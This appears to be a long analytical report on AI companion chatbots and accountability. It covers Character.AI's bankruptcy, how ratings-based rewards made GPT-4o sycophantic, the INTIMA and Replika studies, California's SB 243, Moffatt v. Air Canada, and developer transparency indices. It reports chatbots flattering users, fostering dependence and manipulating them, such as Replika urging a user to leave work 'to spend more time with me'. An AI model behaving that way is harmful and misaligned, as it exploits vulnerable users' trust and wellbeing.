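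Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, while other private suits and several government investigations were still open. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

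The accounts include users' chat histories, which for a companion app can be as intimate as a diary. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling this data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of them. Character.AI says the buyer will receive the data only to keep the app running, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred.

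### How ratings teach a model to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them. It can result from ordinary post-training, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well on a mix of reward signals. Some of these signals measure accuracy or safety, and others measure whether people liked the answer.

Suppose a user who is furious with a manager asks whether to resign that night. The developer's main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

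frank answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The frank answer scores higher only when w is below one third. At a weight of 0.2 it scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, but at 0.4 it scores lower, 0.68 to 0.72. A modest change in w can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to give, even if no one at the company wants it to flatter users.

OpenAI describes something similar in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing a GPT-4o update that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

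The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said that this was "the wrong call". The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, because people enjoy flattery and a flattering model will therefore score well on a test of whether they like it.

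Users also give a thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before any effect on their friendships or sleep could appear. In its first post about the episode, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The withdrawn update can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before its release. But the plaintiffs say GPT-4o was already sycophantic when OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and that OpenAI ignored internal warnings. OpenAI's explanation of the update shows how a model could become sycophantic and still pass the company's tests, but not that the earlier version was sycophantic.

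### Why single answers look harmless

Repetition may make a kind chatbot reply harmful. A tester who saw "I'm always here to listen" sent once to someone who'd had a bad day would have no reason to object, but the same reply every night for six months may harm a teenager who has stopped calling friends. Ryan McBain, a researcher at the RAND research institute quoted by Fortune (2025), says that conversations that start off harmless "can evolve in various directions".

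On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safety training works more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation gets longer.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark for behaviour that encourages attachment. The researchers used 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions to compile a list of things users do, such as naming the chatbot, confiding grief, or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of these behaviours, and the researchers sent each message once to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

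Another model, Qwen-3, graded the replies for four traits that reinforce companionship (flattery, humanlike claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and setting the chatbot above other people) and four that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting a friend or a professional. All four models showed more of the reinforcing traits than of the boundary-setting ones. Gemma-3's replies leaned most towards companionship and Phi-4's least. Setting the chatbot above other people was the rarest reinforcing trait.

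The commercial models had different weak points. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users declared love or friendship, but when users described grief or loneliness, it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3 and fewer than o3-mini. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable, which fits Claude's results better than o3-mini's. They report no check of Qwen-3's grades against human judgement. Some replies that count as reinforcing, such as a sympathetic follow-up question, may be what a good listener would say.

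INTIMA tests single answers, and none of its 368 messages depends on an earlier one. By the family's count, the whole set amounts to little more than one day of Adam's chats in April. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's categories to each reply as a user reveals more and more, but its users are simulated, so it can't measure how the replies affect people.

### What real conversations with Replika contain

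In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied users' conversations with Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. They collected 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit up to March 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers classified 2,000 by hand, and GPT-4o classified the rest.

The researchers flagged 29.3% of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Of the harmful instances, 34.3% were harassment or violence, often unwanted sexual advances. Another 25.9% were what they call relational transgressions, such as dismissing a user's feelings. About 1,000 excerpts, under 3% of the total, showed control or manipulation, the behaviours closest to fostering dependence. In one, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me".

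People post screenshots that are funny, touching or shocking, so the 29.3% figure isn't the share of all Replika conversations that are harmful. It may be too high even for the posted excerpts. Human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7%, while GPT-4o's rate on the rest works out to 29.7%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so GPT-4o probably flagged many excerpts that a person would not have. The excerpts also predate today's models, and they are only a few exchanges long, so they can't show a change over months.

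Neither INTIMA nor the Replika study followed users to see whether they became dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, provides better evidence on cause. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, and to talk about personal or other topics. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have chatted more, and Adam's rising use is ambiguous in the same way. Four weeks is also short compared with the seven months in the Raines' complaint.

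### Age checks, crisis referrals and California's law

Companies have concentrated on minors and emergencies. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, and parents who use them receive safety alerts about their teenagers. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify and was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Of these measures, the tests are the most relevant to harm that develops gradually. OpenAI reports "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls but gives no figures and no evidence that the controls have prevented harm.

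California wrote one of the first laws for these products, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer-service bots. As passed, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services
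- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year from July 2027 how many crisis referrals they made

Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties deal with emergencies better than with dependence. In one INTIMA example, Gemma-3 wrote that as an AI it doesn't experience things as humans do, but that the user's message had brightened its day and it was grateful for the user. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human would hardly have changed the effect of that reply. Someone who chats for an hour every evening will never see the three-hour reminder. The number of referrals is also weak evidence of whether anyone got help. By OpenAI's figure, Adam alone would have added more than 100 referrals to such a report.

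Age checks don't protect adults, who can reasonably object to stricter limits. Many people use companion apps because they are lonely, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the apps reduced loneliness and distress. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may know what it is and prefer it to an empty house. Taking such a companion away can also hurt people. Luka, Replika's maker, abruptly removed erotic role-play in early 2023 after complaints about unwanted advances, then restored it for some users a month later. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues links sudden changes like this to distress among dependent users.

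I think the objection is right about banning companions for adults, but it doesn't cover everything the products do. Someone who asks for help with chemistry hasn't chosen a companion, so a general assistant should not drift into being one. An adult who wants an affectionate character hasn't agreed to let it discourage them from going to work or seeing friends. A law could prohibit replies that do this and still allow affection. Testers can already look for such replies, since setting the chatbot above other people is one of INTIMA's categories. The replies are rare, which suggests that developers could remove them without making their products much colder.

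## The Air Canada ruling and who answers for a chatbot

In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, in a dispute over the price of two flights. The Raine and Garcia suits have not produced a final judgment on that question.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with a rule that nobody could claim the fare after travelling.

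Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still didn't pay, and Moffatt claimed C$880.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal interpreted this, in its own words rather than the airline's, as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". It held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

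Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada's strongest argument was that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one against the other.

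With interest and fees, the award came to C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (The tribunal made two C$10 slips in its sums, both in the airline's favour. By its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

### What the ruling leaves open

The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000 online, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its decisions don't bind courts, but judges may still find the reasoning persuasive because it treats a chatbot much as the law already treats a web page.

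It is less clear how careful a company has to be. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not describe what reasonable care would have involved. If the airline had tested the chatbot on 5,000 questions about fares, corrected the errors and then missed this one, it might have won. A contract term might also have helped, but Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the tariff terms it relied on.

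The ruling also doesn't cover the chatbot's developer, because Moffatt sued only the airline. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may well have been an older kind that picks from answers written by staff. That wouldn't change the tribunal's main point, but it would affect how far the finding of carelessness applies to generative models, because a company can read every scripted answer in advance but not every answer a language model might give.

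### Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

Some philosophers think this difference removes the basis for blaming anyone. Matthias made the original argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

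Matthias argues that machines that learn do not fit this scheme. One example is a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower, and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed since it left the factory, and nobody in the building chose this behaviour either. If nobody had enough control over the machine, blaming anybody would be unjust, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic.

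Unlike the lift, most language models have weights that stay fixed between releases. But Matthias also argues that the maker of a neural network cannot read what the network has learned and can only test it, and this argument does apply to language models.

The weakness of both arguments is that they concern particular outputs. Perhaps nobody at Air Canada could have predicted the sentence that Moffatt read, but the airline could easily have predicted that a chatbot would sometimes get the fare rules wrong, and it used one anyway. Matthias replies to a similar point that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help in assigning responsibility. Yet we blame a speeding driver who couldn't have known which pedestrian would step into the road. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of the dangers.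 The same reasoning applies to an airline that gives its customers an unchecked chatbot.

### Whether there are four gaps or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias describes only one of four gaps. The table applies all four gaps to Air Canada.

| Gap | What is missing | The airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | No gap, since the airline could have checked answers about its own fares |
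| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and why | A gap, since Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to citizens | Does not arise for a private airline, but would for an immigration office |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Probably the main failure, since the chatbot and the linked page contradicted each other |

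All the gaps in the third column can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations have always produced them, because so many people contribute to each decision. They also warn against treating new liability rules as a complete solution. An award of C$812 compensates one customer, but it costs an airline less than paying staff to answer questions, so by itself it gives the airline little reason to assign someone to check the chatbot.

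Other philosophers deny that there is a problem. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that people accept this if the builders minimised the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the dispute about AI is largely over what the standard should be. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. That may be true for agonising decisions, but the argument doesn't extend to refunds.

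Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. On this account, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. When prevention fails, the duty to prevent accidents becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which includes giving the parents an explanation.

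Kiener adds that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. If an engineer's software and an owner's choice of tyres together cause a crash, the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash. Likewise, Moffatt could have demanded answers from the managers who approved the chatbot and from whoever built it.

This contradicts Matthias less than it seems to, because Kiener separates owing an explanation for a harm from deserving blame or having to pay for it. Moffatt wanted money, which explanations from five companies would not have provided. Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is hard to deal with in practice. The tribunal solved this by holding liable the company Moffatt had dealt with, Air Canada, which could then decide whether to pursue anyone else.

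### Less credit and the same blame

The same questions arise for people who publish what a model writes. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that these users can deserve blame more easily than credit. A person must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for something good, and a model reduces the need for all three. Carelessness is enough to deserve blame for something bad. Someone who publishes a model's essay without reading it properly therefore earns little praise if it helps people but full blame if it harms them.

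Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public agrees in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. In 2023 they asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional character who skims a blog post and puts it online. Robin writes the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one trained further on Robin's own writing. The post then either helps or harms many people, and each participant rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in points compared with writing by hand, and an asterisk marks changes unlikely to be due to chance. It omits Singapore, where a programming error spoiled that comparison.

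| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit for using a standard model, and they did not clearly blame Robin less in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. Robin lost much less credit with the personalised model, perhaps because people felt that Robin's earlier work had gone into it.

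Robin only skims the post in every version of the experiment, so the results show that careless people are still blamed when they use AI, but not what people think of a user who checked every claim and still missed an error. Participants also didn't rate the model's developer, so someone who gave Robin 80 points of blame might have given the developer 80 as well.

Earp and colleagues note that the asymmetry could also encourage people to hide their use of AI, since admitting it reduces the credit they receive. Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that, if the argument is right, people who rely more on these tools will face more potential blame and less potential praise.

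Not everyone who uses a chatbot has a duty to check what it writes. Robin presented the text to others, as the lawyers in Mata did, and so had a duty to check it. Moffatt only read the chatbot's answer and acted on it, and the tribunal saw no duty for him to check it. Air Canada was in Robin's position because it presented the chatbot's answers to the public as its own.

### Dividing duties between developer, deployer and user

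Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, divide responsibility according to what each party can influence. Developers should build models that are robust and honest about their limits. Institutions that deploy the models should set policies, train their staff and check important outputs. Users are responsible for how they ask and for what they do with the answer. (Societies also have a part, through laws and norms.)

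In one example, a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and then presents the result as a neutral review. The user is at fault for rigging the question. The developer is also at fault if the model complies and invents references, and so is the institution if it lets the text influence decisions without verifying it.

Under this approach, who is responsible depends on the fault. Only Air Canada knew its own fare rules, so the airline was mainly responsible for preventing wrong answers about them, whoever built the chatbot. A developer is better placed to stop a model from making up rules when it has no information, or from altering photographs to make people appear undressed.

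Inside the developer's company, someone still has to do the work. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the one on labelling. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.1 requires developers to define and assign four responsibilities. In broad terms, they are:

- **oversight**, which means supervising how the company handles risk
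- **ownership**, which means managing the risks and dealing with serious incidents
- **support and monitoring**, which means helping the risk owners and following how well their measures work
- **assurance**, which means checking for the company's leaders that the whole arrangement is adequate

Measure 8.2 also requires that these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This scheme directly addresses the active responsibility gap, because a named risk owner can't assume that the problem belongs to someone else. But it covers only systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and all four roles are within the developer's organisation, so it would not have helped Moffatt. An airline could still adopt the idea by making one manager responsible for its chatbot's answers and having another team regularly check them against the fare rules.

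Contracts can undo a sensible division of duties between developers and deployers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot risks. Air Canada can afford lawyers and testers, but a two-person travel agency that installs the same chatbot cannot inspect the model and may have signed a contract that makes it pay for every error. The committee also found that Britain has many regulators with a partial interest in AI but none that coordinates them, which leaves some injured people without redress.

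It proposes a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and would place responsibility for preventing harm on "those who are best able to do so". So far this is only a recommendation to the government. The principle is sound, but a law that simply moved liability from deployers to developers would make it harder for people like Moffatt to get compensation, because they would have to identify a software company, possibly abroad, and sue it over C$880. A bill could instead let customers claim from the deployer, and stop developers from using contracts to avoid reimbursing deployers for faults the developers could have prevented.

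### The record needed when an agent buys something

That arrangement works only if the deployer can prove whose fault it was, which is harder when a model acts through tools as an agent. For example, a traveller might ask an agent for a refundable ticket to Toronto, and the agent might buy a non-refundable one. If one company trained the model, another runs the agent, and a third wrote the add-on that reads airlines' websites, each can blame the other two.

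Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate the shares. A party's causal contribution is

probability of the harm, given what happened − probability of the harm if that party's relevant decisions are removed or neutralised

In a hypothetical test, engineers replay the purchase many times, and it goes wrong in 90% of the runs. Correcting the add-on lowers the failure rate from 90% to 10%, so the add-on's maker contributed 0.8. Adding the confirmation screen that the company running the agent had left out lowers it from 90% to 30%, so that company contributed 0.6. Replacing the model with a neutral substitute lowers it from 90% to 50%, so the model's developer contributed 0.4.

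A contribution counts only if the party could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. Foreseeability depends on what an informed company in that role should have known, so a party can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to test. If all three parties could have foreseen the harm, they share responsibility in the ratio 4:3:2. Any responsibility they don't bear falls to the institutions that could have prevented or absorbed the harm, such as standards bodies and certifiers.

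The formula sets the ratio between the companies' shares but not the institutions' share, so the add-on's maker would bear 44% of the total if the institutions bear nothing, or 22% if they bear half. It also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. If the add-on labels the ticket as refundable and the agent's settings ignore refundability anyway, correcting only one fault would not prevent the harm. Under the formula, both companies then have a contribution of zero and bear no responsibility. Kiener's account handles this case better, since each company must answer in full for a harm that its own fault was enough to cause.

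Even so, the proposal is useful as a guide to what to record. For the ticket, a court would need:

- the traveller's exact request, and the spending limits and permissions that came with it
- the versions of the model, add-on and standing instructions in use, and which company maintained each
- every step in order, including what the airline's website displayed, what the add-on passed to the model and what the agent clicked
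- whether the traveller saw a confirmation screen, and what was on it
- what each company knew beforehand, such as test results, earlier complaints and warnings it had passed on

The last item is easy to forget because it isn't in the agent's log. Without it, a court could work out which part failed but not whether anyone should have expected the failure.

Hu and colleagues also trained software to flag runs in progress that are likely to fail. On a benchmark of web tasks, a badly aimed search early in a run had a risk score of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for a well-aimed one. The researchers blame the add-on's developer for the bad search, because the developer set no limits on what the add-on retrieves. But the score measures only the risk of failure and doesn't establish who was at fault, since the model might have chosen the wrong search terms by itself. Hu and colleagues also argue that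 the presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive could not apply when harm comes from how components interact rather than from any one of them. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

Detailed records cost money, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this favours large companies. The records would also contain many details of the user's private life, and the company holding them would often be the one the user wants to sue. Moffatt's case was simpler because a screenshot of the chat was enough to prove what the chatbot had written, whereas a traveller whose AI agent bought the ticket unattended would have no screenshot.

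The tribunal dealt with a similar imbalance over the price of the bereavement fare. Air Canada was best placed to prove what the fare would have been but offered no evidence, so the tribunal assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. Courts could treat a missing agent log the same way, which would give companies a good reason to keep one.

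## Four chatbot developers measured against their own promises

Moffatt had a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had written. Someone judging whether a developer is responsible in general has no such record and usually has to start from what the company writes about itself. In October 2025, two researchers at George Washington University tested four companies against their own statements.

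### Websites, technical reports and five questions

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, studied OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They found no agreed definition of responsible AI, so they made one from 29 keywords, including "safe", "fair", "open" and "human rights". They then read the companies' websites, counted the keywords in technical reports with text-analysis software, and asked each chatbot five questions.

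Google's website had the most on the subject, including a set of AI principles and a yearly progress report. OpenAI and xAI wrote mainly about safety, xAI more briefly. DeepSeek's American site did not mention responsible AI, though Aaronson and Moreno found a DeepSeek pledge on bias, privacy and energy use on a Pakistani site that may not belong to the company. None of the four explained how its principles had shaped its chatbot or named an employee, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI.

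The technical reports of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek contained 391 keywords in about 97,900 words. Nearly half of these, 184, were "safety" or "safe", while "human rights", "equitable" and "sustainable" never appeared. xAI had not published a technical report when the research ended.

The five questions were about how the developer had trained the chatbot to respect users' rights, promote democratic values, be fair, and be inclusive, and how users' feedback had changed it. The four chatbots gave similar answers about careful data selection, human ratings and filters. When asked about rights, all four discussed only privacy. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the developers have not made responsible AI a priority, and that Google seems the most committed.

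### Why the counts and the answers are weak evidence

Keywords make up about 0.4% of the text of the three reports (391 of 97,900 words). The paper gives their share as .004%, which is too low by a factor of 100.

Even the correct figure is hard to interpret. It amounts to one keyword in every 250 words, and nobody has established how often a responsible company's technical report should mention fairness. The count would rise even if a company wrote that it had skipped its safety tests. The software also counted "accounted" towards accountability and "responsiveness" towards responsibility. More than half of DeepSeek's 65 keywords were "open" or "openness", which would probably appear in a report on a freely downloadable model anyway.

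Some of the paper's statements don't match its table. It credits Google with a broader range of terms than OpenAI, but the table shows that OpenAI's report uses terms from 18 of the 24 groups and Google's uses terms from 12. It finds that all four companies made "significant mention of safety", although DeepSeek's report used the word once and xAI had no report to count. OpenAI's report describes GPT-4, but the researchers questioned GPT-4o, a later model.

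The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence. A language model has no access to a record of its own training. It produces a likely answer, and a question that begins "How was the model trained to ensure that it respects user rights?" makes a reassuring answer likely. DeepSeek's chatbot replied that its developer had designed it to promote democratic values, a subject that DeepSeek's technical report never mentions. Aaronson and Moreno anticipate this objection and reply that the answers still reflect the developers' training priorities. That may be partly true, but the answers could equally reflect training to sound responsible.

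The researchers would have learned more by testing what the chatbots do. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot said it would refuse a request for a named person's phone number, and they could have made such requests and counted the refusals. They come closest to comparing claims with practice on privacy. All four chatbots said they protected it, yet news outlets had reported that users' conversations with Grok and ChatGPT appeared in ordinary search results.

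The finding about accountability is the most solid, because anyone can check whether a website names someone. Someone inside the companies may still have the job, even if a person with a complaint can't tell whom to write to. Measure 8.1 of the European code on general-purpose models requires signatories to assign such roles, and Google's technical report mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews early assessments.

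### Safety results that developers don't report

A stronger check is which test results a company publishes. Stanford HAI listed nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, such as BBQ for social bias and SimpleQA for factual accuracy, and recorded which of them the developers of seven leading models had reported. The developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 possible responsible-AI results. Claude Opus 4.5 had three of those five, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large had one each. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had none. Developers have since replaced most of these models and may report more now.

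A blank cell means only that the developer didn't publish a result on that test. Stanford HAI notes that leading developers run internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely use shared tests that would let outsiders compare models. Independent tests fill some of the gap, as AILuminate and HELM Safety do for written answers, but most concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics. One reason is that fairness depends on the setting, so a measure designed for a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic. That is a poor excuse for not reporting how often a model refuses harmful requests, which testers can measure in much the same way for every chatbot.

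### How much of the fall in transparency is real

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies for protecting whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024.

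The two averages behind that large fall measure different things. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were unchanged. The researchers made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for stating that its model could generate text, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also joined the index, with an average score of 21.5. Only seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers in 2025, half as many as the year before, so the researchers had to search for public information about the other six. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they disclose information that the researchers couldn't find by searching.

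Comparing the same companies across the two years removes some of these differences. The table is calculated from the published scores. Its last two rows leave out AI21 Labs, whose score also fell slightly.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Eight companies scored in both years | 53 | 47 | −6 |
| Six of the eight that wrote their own reports both times | 53 | 52 | −1 |

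About two-thirds of the headline fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were included. The small change in the last row combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Nobody can tell exactly how much the new indicators contributed to these changes, though IBM and Writer improved under them.

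The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Several important developers do disclose less than they did, though the fall from 58 to 40 greatly exaggerates the general trend.

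The index also allows a better comparison of the four companies in the George Washington study. The row on risks covers five indicators, including whether the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results.

| | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in technical report (Aaronson and Moreno) | 125 | 201 | 65 | No report |
| Transparency score out of 100 (Wan and colleagues) | 41 | 35 | 32 | 14 |
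| Share of points on risks (Wan and colleagues) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of nine (Stanford HAI) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the index, Google ranks above OpenAI on overall disclosure, as it does in Aaronson and Moreno's judgement, but well below it on disclosure of risks. The index supports the finding on accountability, since only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model.

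A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models behave well. A developer can earn a point for publishing risk tests even if the results are very poor. Buyers can at least see those results and choose another model.

### What the available tests cover

Even a developer that wanted to publish everything would lack good tests for some problems. Raza and colleagues reviewed research on responsible generative AI up to December 2025 and rated 20 safety benchmarks on ten criteria. For each criterion, two reviewers gave a benchmark 0 points for no coverage, 1 for partial coverage or 2 for strong coverage, then divided its total by the maximum of 20. The broadest benchmark, Rainbow Teaming, scored 0.50 out of 1.

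In Raza and colleagues' table, 16 of the 20 benchmarks deal at least partly with bias and 16 with toxic content. Seven deal with privacy, four with failures of a whole system, such as an agent misusing its tools, and two with deepfakes. They also find few tests of provenance (whether people can trace where content came from), although it isn't one of their ten criteria.

The review's abstract gives the number of studies as 232, but its method section arrives at 142 after excluding 230 of 372 full texts. Some benchmark scores differ slightly between the text and the table. XSTest gets full marks for privacy, which is puzzling because it mainly measures whether models refuse harmless requests. None of this changes the main pattern, because a few disputed ratings can't close the gap between 16 benchmarks and four.

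Because of this gap, a company can publish good results on every popular benchmark and still have almost no evidence about its agents. An agent's mistake may harm a user more than an offensive sentence would.

### What incident counts can't show

Incident records describe what went wrong instead of what a company promised, but calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of times people used AI, which the AI Incident Database doesn't record. The database's count, mentioned earlier, rose by 55% in 2025, from 233 to 362. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if use doubled between the two years, but rose by about 30% if use grew by 20%.

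The count also depends on how incidents are collected. Human editors review each entry in the database, and Stanford HAI warns that coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database had for all of 2025. Entries also vary in scale, from one wrong answer to millions of sexualised pictures.

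A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at the organisations affected, but the figures depend on companies noticing and admitting their own failures. They also cover companies that use AI for many purposes, so they can't be used to tell whether Google's models cause more harm than OpenAI's.

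### Whether "responsible AI" is public relations

Critics say that companies use the phrase "responsible AI" mainly to look good. Raza and colleagues warn that principles without practice lead to "safetywashing", a term modelled on the "greenwashing" of polluting companies. A page of principles is easy to write, and it may reassure customers and persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary.

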